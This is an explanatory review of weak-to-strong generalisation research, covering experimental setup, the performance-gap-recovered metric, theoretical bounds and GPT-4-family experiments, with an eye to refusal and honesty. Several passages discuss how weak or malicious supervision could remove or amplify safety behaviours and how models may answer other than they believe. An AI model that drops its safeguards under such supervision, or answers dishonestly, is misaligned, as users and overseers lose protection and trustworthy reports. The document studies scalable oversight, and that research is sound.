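# Weak-to-strong generalisation and the safety behaviour of stronger models

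## What weak-to-strong generalisation is and what counts as a safety behaviour

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a capable AI model learns from the judgements of a less capable one and ends up better than its teacher. Researchers study it because people may have to train AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge, and would then need their flawed judgements to still produce a model that does what they meant. Besides correct answers, developers want safety behaviours from a strong model, such as refusing to help with a crime and reporting honestly on what it has done. It is less clear how a weak teacher affects these behaviours.

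Today developers shape models largely by judging their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper that first set up these experiments, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No human reviewer could reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. If the reviewer approves code with a hidden flaw, training rewards the model for writing flawed code.

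*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that supervision also breaks down when an agent (a model that takes actions by itself) works faster than a person can review, even if the person would have understood the work. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) examines what could replace scarce human judgement in training, such as automatic evaluators or feedback from the model's environment.

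The general problem is called scalable oversight, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes as the search for reliable supervision of systems whose abilities may exceed the evaluator's. Much of that work tries to strengthen the evaluator, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or by breaking a hard question into parts that a person can check. Weak-to-strong research leaves the evaluator weak and studies how well the stronger student can perform under its supervision.

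### The substitute experiment

It is hard to test directly whether a model turns out well when the people training it cannot check its work, because the test itself requires someone to check that work. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's summary of the research, therefore proposes an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model stands in for the future system. The experimenters choose tasks whose correct answers they know, withhold those answers from the large model during training, and then use them to grade it.

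Take a task with yes-or-no answers. The experiment has three steps.

1. Make the weak supervisor. The experimenters train a small model on examples with correct answers, then have it label a fresh batch of examples. The batch has to be fresh, since on its own training examples the small model might simply repeat answers it had memorised. Its labels are often "soft", which means that they record a probability, such as 70% yes, and not a bare verdict.
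2. Train the strong student. A large model learns from the small model's labels alone. Some of them are wrong, and nothing in the data marks which.
3. Train the strong ceiling. Another copy of the large model learns from the correct labels. Its score stands for what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

Researchers then test all three models on the same questions, none of which appeared in the models' training. EleutherAI, an open research group that repeated the experiment with publicly available models, uses four separate sets of data: one to train the teacher, one to train the student, one to decide when to stop training the student, and one for the final test. The set used to decide when to stop has only the teacher's labels, because correct labels would give the student help that no real weak supervisor could offer.

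The setup has changed little since 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) follows the same three steps, and *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses a teacher with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a student with four billion. The teacher can also demonstrate what it considers ideal answers instead of giving verdicts, as in the general description in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

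A weak-to-strong experiment fails if the large model copies its teacher perfectly, because the model has then lost whatever it could do beyond that teacher. This differs from distillation, in which a small student learns from the outputs of a more powerful teacher and a perfect copy is the best outcome one can hope for.

### Performance gap recovered

Researchers usually score the outcome as the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60% of the test questions correctly, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%:

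$$
\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak}}=\frac{70-60}{80-60}=0.5
$$

A PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes have not reduced the student's performance. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and EleutherAI points out that a student which imitated its teacher perfectly, errors included, would score 0. A student can therefore get a lower PGR by learning its training task too well. A student that did worse than its teacher would have a negative PGR, such as −0.1 for a student that scored 58%.

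PGR is a ratio, so it can fall even when the student improves. Suppose the same student is trained by a better teacher, one that scores 70%, and now reaches 74%. The student has improved by four points, but its PGR has fallen from 0.5 to 4/10, or 0.4, because the teacher improved by ten. Someone who wants the best possible model should prefer the second arrangement, though the first is more interesting for studying how far a student can outperform its teacher. Comparing PGR across different teachers confuses these two aims unless the raw scores are also reported.

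PGR is also unreliable when the teacher and ceiling scores are close together. With a teacher at 60% and a ceiling at 62%, one more correct answer per hundred questions changes the PGR by 0.5. If the teacher beats the ceiling, which does happen, PGR is meaningless. For example, a teacher at 80%, a ceiling at 78% and a student at 76% give a PGR of 2, though the student is the worst of the three. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid in such cases and omits it. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports plain test accuracy, along with the teacher's score (the "weak floor") and the ceiling. It also describes the ceiling as the most the strong model can reach *with that particular set of correct solutions*. A student can therefore exceed the ceiling, which is only the score of another trained model.

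Experimenters may have a small number of correct labels, and training the strong model on those could work better than using the weak teacher, even when the PGR is good. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which divides the error of the strong model trained on the correct labels by the error of the weak-to-strong student. (Strictly, the errors are "excess risks", the part of the error above the unavoidable minimum, which is assumed to be zero here.) If the few correct labels bring the strong model to 75% accuracy and weak supervision brings it to 70%, the ratio is 25/30, or about 0.83. A ratio below 1 means that training on the correct labels worked better than using the weak teacher, which a PGR of 0.5 would not have shown.

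PGR cannot be calculated in the situation that the experiment imitates, because people who cannot judge the work have no correct labels and so cannot measure the ceiling.

### What a weak teacher has to supply

The usual explanation for why a student can do better than the labels it learns from is what it learnt earlier, in pretraining. In this stage, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of text and other data, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Fine-tuning is a much smaller stage that follows, in which the developer trains the model further on a chosen set of examples. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly intervene during fine-tuning, when the student has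 already learnt a great deal that its teacher never did.

RLHF also belongs to the later stage, and it usually involves a second model. People compare several answers to the same query, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant therefore learns human judgement indirectly, along with any errors the reward model has picked up. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervision might one day produce reward models and safety classifiers (models that sort content into safe and unsafe) with better judgement than the people who trained them. Developers could then use these to train their other models.

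The hope is that a weak supervisor can elicit knowledge or abilities that the strong model already has, rather than having to teach it new ones. The argument is that a model that can write complicated code should also have some grasp of whether the code follows the user's instructions, so the supervisor only has to indicate which question to answer. An equally natural possibility is that the strong model may learn to predict what the supervisor would say, including its mistakes, because that is what it is trained to do.

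Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the distinction precise (what they call creation is teaching in the sense used here). They define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours that it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Training that only makes behaviours within this set more or less likely is elicitation. Training that enlarges the set is creation. As long as fine-tuning keeps a model near its starting point, they describe its effect as a reweighting:

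$$
q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to request $x$, $R$ is the reward for that answer, $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the base model, and $q$ is the probability of the answer after training. Suppose a base model refuses some dangerous request 1% of the time and complies 99% of the time. Refusal becomes the more likely response once its reward exceeds the reward for complying by more than $\beta \ln 99$, or about $4.6\beta$. A rare behaviour can therefore become the most likely one quite suddenly, without the model learning anything new. If the base model never refused, $p_0$ for refusal would be zero, and no finite reward would make the model refuse.

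Language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so Li and Liu ask what a model can reach on a realistic budget. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only after many attempts, and some require a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling will almost never complete. The boundary between reachable and unreachable behaviour depends on the budget, and Li and Liu offer it as a diagnostic idea with no single agreed way to measure it. The type of training also doesn't determine whether an ability is new to the model. Imitating demonstrations can add new abilities if the demonstrations come from a better source, and reinforcement learning may only amplify abilities the model already had.

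Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, note that a model with a hidden ability and a model without that ability can score the same before training and improve by the same amount after it. They propose measuring how much information the training examples add to the model. Each label takes some number of bits to record, and it takes more if the model gave it a lower probability beforehand. They add up these bits over the first pass through the data, then subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples.

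An invented example shows why this helps. Two models start at chance on a yes-or-no task, with a loss of 1 bit per label, and after a thousand examples both have reached 0.1 bits. The first got there within ten examples, so it absorbed about 9 bits. The second improved evenly throughout and absorbed about 450. Although their scores before and after are the same, the first model seems to have already had the ability, while the second seems to have had to acquire it. The difference also matters for safety, because bringing out an ability that is already present may take only a little data and computing power, which is within reach of people with few resources.

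A weak teacher is badly placed to teach, since it lacks the knowledge itself. It may be quite well placed to elicit.

### Safety behaviours

A safety behaviour is a disposition, learned in training, to act in a certain way in certain situations. The standard example is refusing harmful requests, and others include avoiding toxic text and being honest. Burns and colleagues take honesty to mean that a model reports what it believes to be true, whereas truthfulness means that the report is true. A weak model can therefore be honest but often wrong, and a strong model may give a different answer from the one it knows to be right. Developers also put filters around a model to block harmful inputs or outputs. The word "guardrail" covers both filters and trained dispositions, but a student could learn only the dispositions from a teacher's labels.

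Recognising that a request is harmful and being disposed to refuse it seem to be separate things in language models. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined the internal states of three open chat models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and found separate signals for harmfulness and refusal. When a model complied with a harmful request, its internal state still mostly resembled the state that harmful requests produce. A model can also refuse a harmless request, a fault known as over-refusal, while its internal state resembles the one that harmless requests produce. These models are small by current standards, and calling such a signal a belief is an interpretation. Still, the result makes it hard to treat a refusal as simply the result of a judgement about harm.

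What an experiment on safety can establish therefore depends on the student's task. If the task is to label requests as harmful or harmless, a high PGR is evidence that the student can recognise harmful requests, but it leaves open how the same model would respond to a user who made one. If the task is to respond to users, the experiment measures the disposition, but the score must be chosen carefully. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on harmful requests, but only 50% on a test split evenly between harmful and harmless ones, which is no better than chance.

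A weak supervisor may not understand a technical request well enough to see the danger in it, or it may see the danger and still set a bad example. The case for elicitation applies mainly to the first failing, because a strong student may well recognise harm that its supervisor missed. It applies much less to the second. A base model has read many examples of both refusal and compliance and can probably produce either, but its knowledge of harm does not determine which it will favour. Li and Liu's formula amplifies whatever the reward picks out, so a reward for complying would shift the probabilities just as readily as a reward for refusing.

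There are therefore two questions about a weak influence on a strong model: whether it can bring out safety behaviours in the stronger model, including in cases the weak supervisor gets wrong, and whether it can remove safety behaviours the stronger model already has. The second question is a practical matter for open-weight models, because anyone can download and alter their parameters and, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their safeguards are easier to remove.

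## Theory: when a student surpasses its teacher and when it copies the errors

Training pushes the strong student to copy its teacher, and a perfect copy would have a PGR of 0. A large model can also memorise more mistakes than a small one, so one might expect it to copy the teacher's errors more faithfully. An explanation of weak-to-strong generalisation therefore has to identify what keeps the student from fitting the teacher's errors while it fits the correct labels.

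Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an example in which weak-to-strong generalisation depends entirely on the student. The teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. One possible student only counts words. It can match the teacher perfectly by putting a positive weight on "incredible", a negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word. It then makes all the teacher's mistakes and can only guess about reviews with neither word.

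A second student starts from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns texts into lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. Suppose a scathing review calls the film "an incredible waste of time", and the teacher labels it positive because of the word "incredible". To agree with that label, this student would also have to call many similar reviews positive, and the teacher has labelled most of those negative. The student therefore matches more of the teacher's labels overall if it calls this review negative, which is the correct label.

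### Errors that break a pattern

Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. They give each example a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases, and assume that the student mostly gives neighbours the same answer. They also assume that wrongly labelled examples have enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property they call expansion. In slightly simplified form, their bound is

$$
\text{student error}\;\le\;\text{disagreement}+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r
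$$

Here $\alpha$ is the teacher's error rate, "disagreement" is how often the student's answers differ from the teacher's labels, and $r$ is the share of examples whose neighbours do not all get the same answer from the student. Expansion is measured by $c$, which is 0 if no correctly labelled example has a wrongly labelled neighbour, and about 1 if any sizeable share of the correctly labelled examples has neighbours among an equal share of the wrongly labelled ones.

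For example, suppose 1,000 prompts fall into 100 groups of ten close paraphrases, and a student always gives the same answer to all ten prompts in a group. Teacher A mislabels three prompts in every group. For each group, the student can give the right answer and disagree with the teacher three times, or give the wrong answer and disagree seven times. Training minimises disagreement, so the student learns to give the right answer for every group and scores 100%, compared with the teacher's 70%.

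Teacher B also scores 70%, but it labels 70 groups perfectly and gets every prompt wrong in the other 30, all of which concern one kind of request. The student can agree with this teacher on every prompt, and training leads it to do so. It therefore scores 70% and repeats all 300 errors.

For teacher A, $c$ is about 1 and $r$ is 0, so the theorem guarantees that the student's error is at most about $0.30+0.30\times(1-1.5)=0.15$, half the teacher's. The student actually makes no errors. For teacher B, no wrongly labelled prompt has a correctly labelled neighbour, so $c$ is 0 and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

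The theorem also requires the teacher to be right more than half the time on each true answer separately. This matters when one answer is rare. If nearly all requests were harmless, a teacher could approve most of the harmful ones and still have high overall accuracy, but it would fail this condition.

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, with the two-word rule as teacher and a simple classifier on top of SentenceBERT as student. On negative reviews the teacher was wrong 11% of the time and the student, in the worst of five training runs, only 4%. On positive reviews the teacher was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%, so the student showed no improvement. The measured expansion was 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive reviews, and the bounds, at 5% and 37%, correctly separated the two cases. The student also did much better than chance on reviews the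 teacher hadn't labelled, with worst-case errors of 16% and 29%. This is one small test, and the search for the least connected examples was only a heuristic, but the result is useful because the theory predicted a failure as well as a success.

### Misfit as a measure of improvement

A different line of work starts from the student's disagreement with its teacher, known as misfit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result that one can write as

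$$
\text{student error}\;\le\;\text{teacher error}-(\text{misfit}-\text{residual})
$$

If the teacher's error is 0.20, the misfit between student and teacher is 0.08 and the residual is 0.01, the student's error is at most $0.20-(0.08-0.01)=0.13$. The student improves on its teacher by roughly the misfit.

The proof is geometrical. Picture every possible labelling rule as a point in space, and suppose that the rules the student can learn form a flat floor. The correct rule lies somewhere on the floor, and the teacher's rule hovers above it. Training takes the student to the point on the floor closest to the teacher, which is the point directly below. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the teacher to the correct rule equals the squared height plus the squared distance along the floor. In the example, 0.20 splits into a height of 0.08, which is the misfit, and 0.12 along the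 floor, which is the student's remaining error. (The residual of 0.01 then loosens the guarantee from 0.12 to 0.13.)

In this picture, the student keeps only the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. If the student can represent the teacher's wrong rule, misfit is zero and the student copies the rule exactly.

The theorem has three conditions. Error must be measured as squared loss, the average squared gap between the predicted number and the right one. The set of rules the student can learn must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two rules in the set is also in it. This holds if developers train only the last linear layer of a network and freeze the rest, but generally fails if they train the whole network. The problem must also be realisable, meaning that the student can learn the correct rule. The residual covers small departures from realisability and the effect of training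 on a limited number of examples. In the bound, halving the part due to limited data takes sixteen times as many examples.

In experiments on artificial data, where the researchers knew the correct rule, the improvement matched the misfit almost exactly. They also trained students to predict chemical properties of molecules and found that misfit helped them choose between students. On Lipop, a dataset about how readily molecules dissolve in fat, they ranked eight teachers by error minus misfit, and the top-ranked teacher had produced the best student. For that teacher, error minus misfit was 0.90, but the student's actual error was 1.07, so the residual must have been at least 0.17, which is too large to ignore.

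Misfit is attractive for supervision because developers can measure it without correct answers, but it does not show whether the student was right to disagree with its teacher. Charikar and colleagues demonstrated this by having an eight-layer network teach a two-layer one. The small network could not represent the correct rule, so misfit measured how much *worse* the student was than its teacher. The same reversal occurred with the larger network as the student when they sharply cut the pretraining data, because the larger network then had the poorer representation. Someone who sees only the disagreement would need another reason to believe that the student is more accurate.

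The restriction to squared loss is serious because language models usually learn with cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a model for giving the correct label a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to Bregman divergences, a broad family of error measures that includes both losses. They also weaken the convexity condition by letting the student be a blend of $k$ strong models, but this adds an error term that vanishes as $k$ grows.

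### Averaging over possible teachers

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) drops the assumptions of convexity and realisability. In exchange, its inequality holds only on average over many training runs and is not guaranteed for any individual student. Bias here is the error that remains after averaging over the runs, and variance is the scatter around that average.

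If the teacher were trained many times on different samples of data, the resulting teachers would differ somewhat, and many of them could have led to the same student. Xu and colleagues call the average of the teachers that could have led to a given student the posterior mean teacher. If the student's predictions match that average, the residual is zero and the student is better than a typical single teacher by exactly the scatter between teachers.

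Suppose the right score for a request is 0.6 and three teachers give it 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean squared error is about 0.027, but a student that gives their average score, 0.6, makes no error. If every teacher's score were 0.3 lower, at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, their mean squared error would be about 0.117, and the student's score of 0.3 would have a squared error of 0.09. The student's squared error is about 0.027 below the teachers' mean in both cases, because the teachers' scores are equally spread out, but in the second case the student copies the full 0.3 error that the teachers share.

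Xu and colleagues also give the residual explicitly, where earlier misfit bounds had left it vague. For squared loss it is

$$
\varepsilon = 2\sqrt{E\,D}
$$

where $E$ is the student's error and $D$ is its mean squared distance from the posterior mean teacher. The condition is demanding. With a student error of 0.13, a residual of 0.01 requires $D$ to be about 0.0002, a tiny fraction of a misfit of 0.08.

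They do prove that a student can get this close in one simplified setting, a form of linear regression with random features and fewer examples than input dimensions. As the student becomes much larger than the teacher, it approaches the average teacher but still disagrees with any particular one, so it must beat a typical teacher. This holds even if the average teacher is wrong. In this setting, a larger student makes the improvement easier to obtain, but the size of the improvement levels off.

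Their experiments with language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen families fit part of this account. Students trained on the averaged predictions of several teachers had lower test loss than students trained on one teacher's predictions, mostly because their variance was lower. But making the student larger mainly reduced its bias, which accounted for much more of the error than variance did. Lower variance is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The student may also fail to represent some errors that every teacher makes, as Lang and colleagues propose, though the experiments don't isolate that cause.

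With soft labels, a teacher can be only barely right, at 51% against 49%, and ordinary cross-entropy then gives the student little to learn from. Xu and colleagues show that for yes-or-no tasks *reverse* cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the teacher's and student's probabilities, has the same ideal solution however close the labels are to 50%. In their tests, accuracy fell quickly under the ordinary loss as they moved the labels towards 50%, but stayed high under the reverse loss. With the reverse loss, a student can therefore still learn a hesitant teacher's judgement, whether that judgement is right or wrong.

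### Noise, blind spots and overlapping clues

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a teacher's random errors from its structural ones. They study linear regression, in which a prediction is a weighted sum of features, using a standard training method that learns the most prominent features first. A teacher with limited data has some random error in its weight for every feature. A student that stops training early has learnt only the prominent features, so it copies the teacher's error on these in full but strongly damps the error on the others. If the task depends on only a few prominent features, most of the teacher's random error is in the other features, where the student damps it.

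Wu and colleagues prove that such a student does better than its teacher when given enough examples, and that the PGR approaches 1 as the teacher's own training data grow, if the student's training stops at the best point. If training continues too long, the student also begins to learn the less prominent features, along with the teacher's noise about them.

This theorem assumes that both models can represent every feature that matters. A separate result covers the case where the student can represent a relevant feature but the teacher cannot. The student then has an extra error equal to half the square of the feature's weight in the correct rule. For a weight of 0.4, the extra error is $0.4^2/2=0.08$. No amount of teacher-labelled data reduces this error, because the teacher's labels contain no information about the feature, though the student could have learnt it from correct labels.

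A student can sometimes learn to classify examples that its teacher cannot. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses such a case. Its examples resemble images made of patches, some with an easy clue to the label and some with a hard one. In a picture of a dog, for instance, the face might be easy to learn and the tail hard. The teacher is a linear network. The hard clue for each label comes in two opposite forms, which cancel out for a linear model, so any such teacher is right exactly half the time on examples with only hard clues. The student is a nonlinear network that can recognise both forms.

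Some examples contain both kinds of clue. The teacher labels these correctly because it recognises the face, and from them the student can learn to use tails on their own, which its teacher never could. Oh and colleagues prove that with abundant data the student's test error falls almost to zero early in training, while the student still disagrees with many of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training until the student fitted every label raised its error to near the teacher's. With less data, the student memorises irrelevant details of its examples, which is either harmless or ruins the result, depending on how much data there is.

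The two papers reach different conclusions because they model the missing feature differently. In the regression model, it is uncorrelated with every feature the teacher can detect. In the image model, it often appears alongside a feature the teacher recognises, and the proof requires many more examples with both features than with the missing one alone. The teacher's errors on examples with only the missing feature are also random, so they don't consistently push the student towards the wrong answer.

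Something similar could happen with harmful requests. A supervisor might not know that a certain substance is dangerous but still recognise an openly stated wish to hurt someone. If many requests both name the substance and state such a wish, the student may learn that the substance is itself a warning sign. But if most of the requests the supervisor sees name the substance without a stated motive, and it approves them all, the student will learn from the labels that the substance is harmless. This is an extrapolation from a model of image patches, and nobody has proved it for language models.

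### What pretraining contributes

All these explanations depend on what the student can already represent. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect essentially cannot occur in language models without pretraining.

In one mathematical model, learning a task means finding the right direction in a space with very many dimensions. A randomly chosen starting direction is almost at right angles to the correct one. An adaptation of an earlier theorem shows that on hard tasks, those with no simple linear or quadratic trend to follow, a student with a random start makes essentially no progress, even if it learns from correct labels. A weak teacher that is better than chance will therefore outperform that student.

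Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the dominant direction in unlabelled data. If that direction is close enough to the correct one, the student starts in a region where the pull towards the right answer is stronger than the teacher's misleading influence. They prove that the bound on the student's error then falls to a floor that includes the term $2\phi^2/\mu^2$, where $\phi$ is an upper limit on the systematic bias in the teacher's guidance and $\mu$ is the strength of the pull. Halving $\phi$ cuts this term to a quarter, but further training on the same teacher's labels doesn't reduce it. In the proof, the favourable region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees around the correct direction for the three cases they calculate, although in simulations it reached about 50 degrees.

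They then tested the idea on language models, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The checkpoints were copies saved at different stages of pretraining, and models with about one billion parameters taught them. The task was to train reward models, with one dataset for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

Students made from the earliest pretraining checkpoints, such as roughly the first fifteen of Pythia, failed to beat their teacher. Students from later checkpoints did beat it, but with further pretraining their performance eventually fluctuated without improving steadily. The best predictor of success was how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the checkpoint's internal state. For Pythia on harmlessness, this accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance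 and predicted it better than the usual measure of pretraining progress.

Pretraining may be necessary only in some settings. The impossibility theorem applies to a stylised model and to tasks defined so that learning from scratch is hard. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other theoretical work finds weak-to-strong generalisation without pretraining, for example through strong regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data. In the checkpoint experiment, they froze the student and trained only a linear layer on top, so a student with poor representations could not improve them. The experiment is good evidence that the student's existing representations matter, but weaker evidence that a fully trainable student would need them.

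### From theorems to safety behaviours

Under their various assumptions, these results show that a student can drop errors that vary between similar examples, between possible teachers or along features that the task doesn't need. It keeps errors that form a consistent pattern it can represent, unless other examples expose them. The theorems describe simplified models, so applying them to refusal or honesty in a large language model is an inference, which assumes that the model learns a disposition in much the same way as these students learn labels. Real student models do, however, copy some of their teachers' errors.

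If the inference holds, the kind of mistake a supervisor makes matters more than the number of mistakes. A tired reviewer who occasionally approves a harmful request is like teacher A, and the student may become more consistent than the reviewer. Guidelines that overlook one category of harm are like teacher B. Hiring more reviewers to apply the same guidelines would average out their lapses but not fix the omission.

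Average error can also hide such an omission. Every bound here averages error over all examples, usually drawn from the same source as the training data. If one request in a thousand belongs to the overlooked category, a student that handles them all badly loses only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. It could comfortably beat its teacher and recover nearly all of the performance gap while remaining unsafe in the cases that matter most.

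The theorems compare the student with a rule designated as correct, but the proofs don't require that rule to be a good one. Suppose a teacher complies with seven of every ten paraphrases of a harmful request and refuses the other three. A student that treats all ten alike will match its teacher best by complying with every one. This is successful weak-to-strong generalisation, from 70% to 100%, if the target is compliance, but a fall from 30% to 0% if the target is refusal. The teacher must be right more than half the time for such a student to improve on it, because the student makes the teacher's majority behaviour more consistent, whether that behaviour is safe or harmful. Yao and colleagues note that a malicious supervisor could in principle use these techniques to amplify undesirable behaviour.

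Any advantage for safe behaviour would have to come from the student. Pretraining might make some distinctions easier to represent, such as between harmful and harmless requests, and the checkpoint experiment suggests that it does this for harmlessness judgements. But a clear representation of harm helps a student learn either to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. None of these theorems models a student that safety training has already taught to refuse, so they cannot show how much of that training would remain after the student learned from a teacher that complies.

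## Experiments on ordinary tasks: how much a weak teacher can draw out

The theorems describe when a student should beat its teacher, but not how much a large language model will gain. Burns and colleagues measured this gain in 2023 with base models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The models share an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. This range let the researchers pair teachers with students of similar ability and with far stronger ones.

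The experiments used three kinds of task. The first was 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense, inference and the sentiment of a text, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves played so far and must name the best next move. The third was reward modelling, in which the student predicts which of two replies a human rater preferred. OpenAI had used the data for this third task to train ChatGPT's reward models.

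### Results of plain training

In plain training, the student learns the teacher's labels. On the language tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap even when their teachers were far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. The share recovered (PGR) rose with the size of both the teacher and the student, which is encouraging for supervising still larger models.

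Chess showed the opposite trend. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers, and for any given teacher it fell as the student grew. Only pairs close in size did well, with PGRs that could exceed 40%. Some students of very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. PGR can be positive even when this happens, because it compares the student with its teacher and not with its own starting point.

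On reward modelling, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were fairly close in size. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 70%, a student that recovers 10% of the gap scores 61%.

The strong models may have done well on the language tasks partly because the relevant knowledge is easy to elicit. When Burns and colleagues put five correctly answered examples in the prompt and did no fine-tuning, the largest models did about as well on many of these tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. The pretraining text probably contained similar questions and answers.

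An experiment with images avoided this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the two students were simple classifiers on top of DINO, a model trained on unlabelled images. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The better student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. The teacher's labels therefore drew out knowledge that the student had learnt only indirectly.

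### Rewarding the student's own confidence

To weaken the pull towards the teacher's errors, Burns and colleagues changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, so that it also reinforces the student's own answers:

$$
L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f,f_w)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f,\hat f)
$$

Here $f$ is the student's probability that the answer is yes, $f_w$ is the teacher's, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer written as 1 for yes or 0 for no. CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probability and a target. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

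1. The student gives a probability for each example in a batch.
2. The half of the batch with the highest probabilities counts as yes and the other half as no. This suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer, and it stops the student from drifting towards one answer for everything.
3. Training moves the student's probability towards a blend of the two targets, $(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f$.
4. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

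Suppose the teacher gives yes a probability of 0.7, while the student gives it 0.2 and so counts as answering no. At the start of training, the target is the teacher's label, 0.7. Once $\alpha$ has reached 0.75, the target is $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0=0.175$, which favours no. Even if the teacher were certain of yes, the target would only be 0.25. Late in training, the target for the largest students therefore never favours the teacher's answer over their own. The teacher's labels seem to help mainly early in training, by indicating which question the student should be answering.

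With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level teacher performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller students, however, the new loss did slightly worse than plain training, and on some datasets it helped little or made results worse. This is to be expected, because the method reinforces the student's own predictions, which helps only if those predictions are already good.

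The balancing step also limits where the method can be used. If the two answers are not equally common, someone has to estimate their proportions from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues saw negative results from losses of this kind when one answer was much more common than the other. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a safety classifier could well have that problem.

### Smaller steps and better preparation

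Chess students did well only when their teachers were close to them in size, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. A small model teaches a somewhat larger one, which then labels new puzzles for an even larger model. With two intermediate models in the chain, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student instead of levelling off as it had under plain training.

Bootstrapping, in which each generation of models helps to align the next, is also a long-standing proposal for supervising superhuman AI. But in preliminary tests it improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. In those settings PGR had not fallen as the distance between teacher and student grew, so there was little reason to expect shorter steps to help.

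A different kind of preparation did help with reward modelling. Before the student saw any labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and replies, including replies that raters disliked, without marking which those were. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had the same preparation. One explanation is that this training makes the qualities that distinguish good replies more prominent in the student's internal state, so the student can learn them more easily from weak labels. The replies may also have given the student extra information about quality, because some came from people or from stronger models.

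Many other techniques failed in early tests, although the researchers did not fully tune them. Stronger regularisation did not help, nor did training the student to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. Keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when the teacher was right about 60% of the time, but not when it was right 70% to 80% of the time.

### How far students imitate their teachers

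With unlimited examples, plain training should eventually produce a perfect copy of the teacher. Burns and colleagues looked for signs of this by testing students against the correct labels throughout training. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its teacher, accuracy often rose and then began to fall well before the student had gone through the data once. Ordinary overfitting comes from memorising repeated examples, but here every example was new, so the student must have been learning the teacher's errors as a general pattern.

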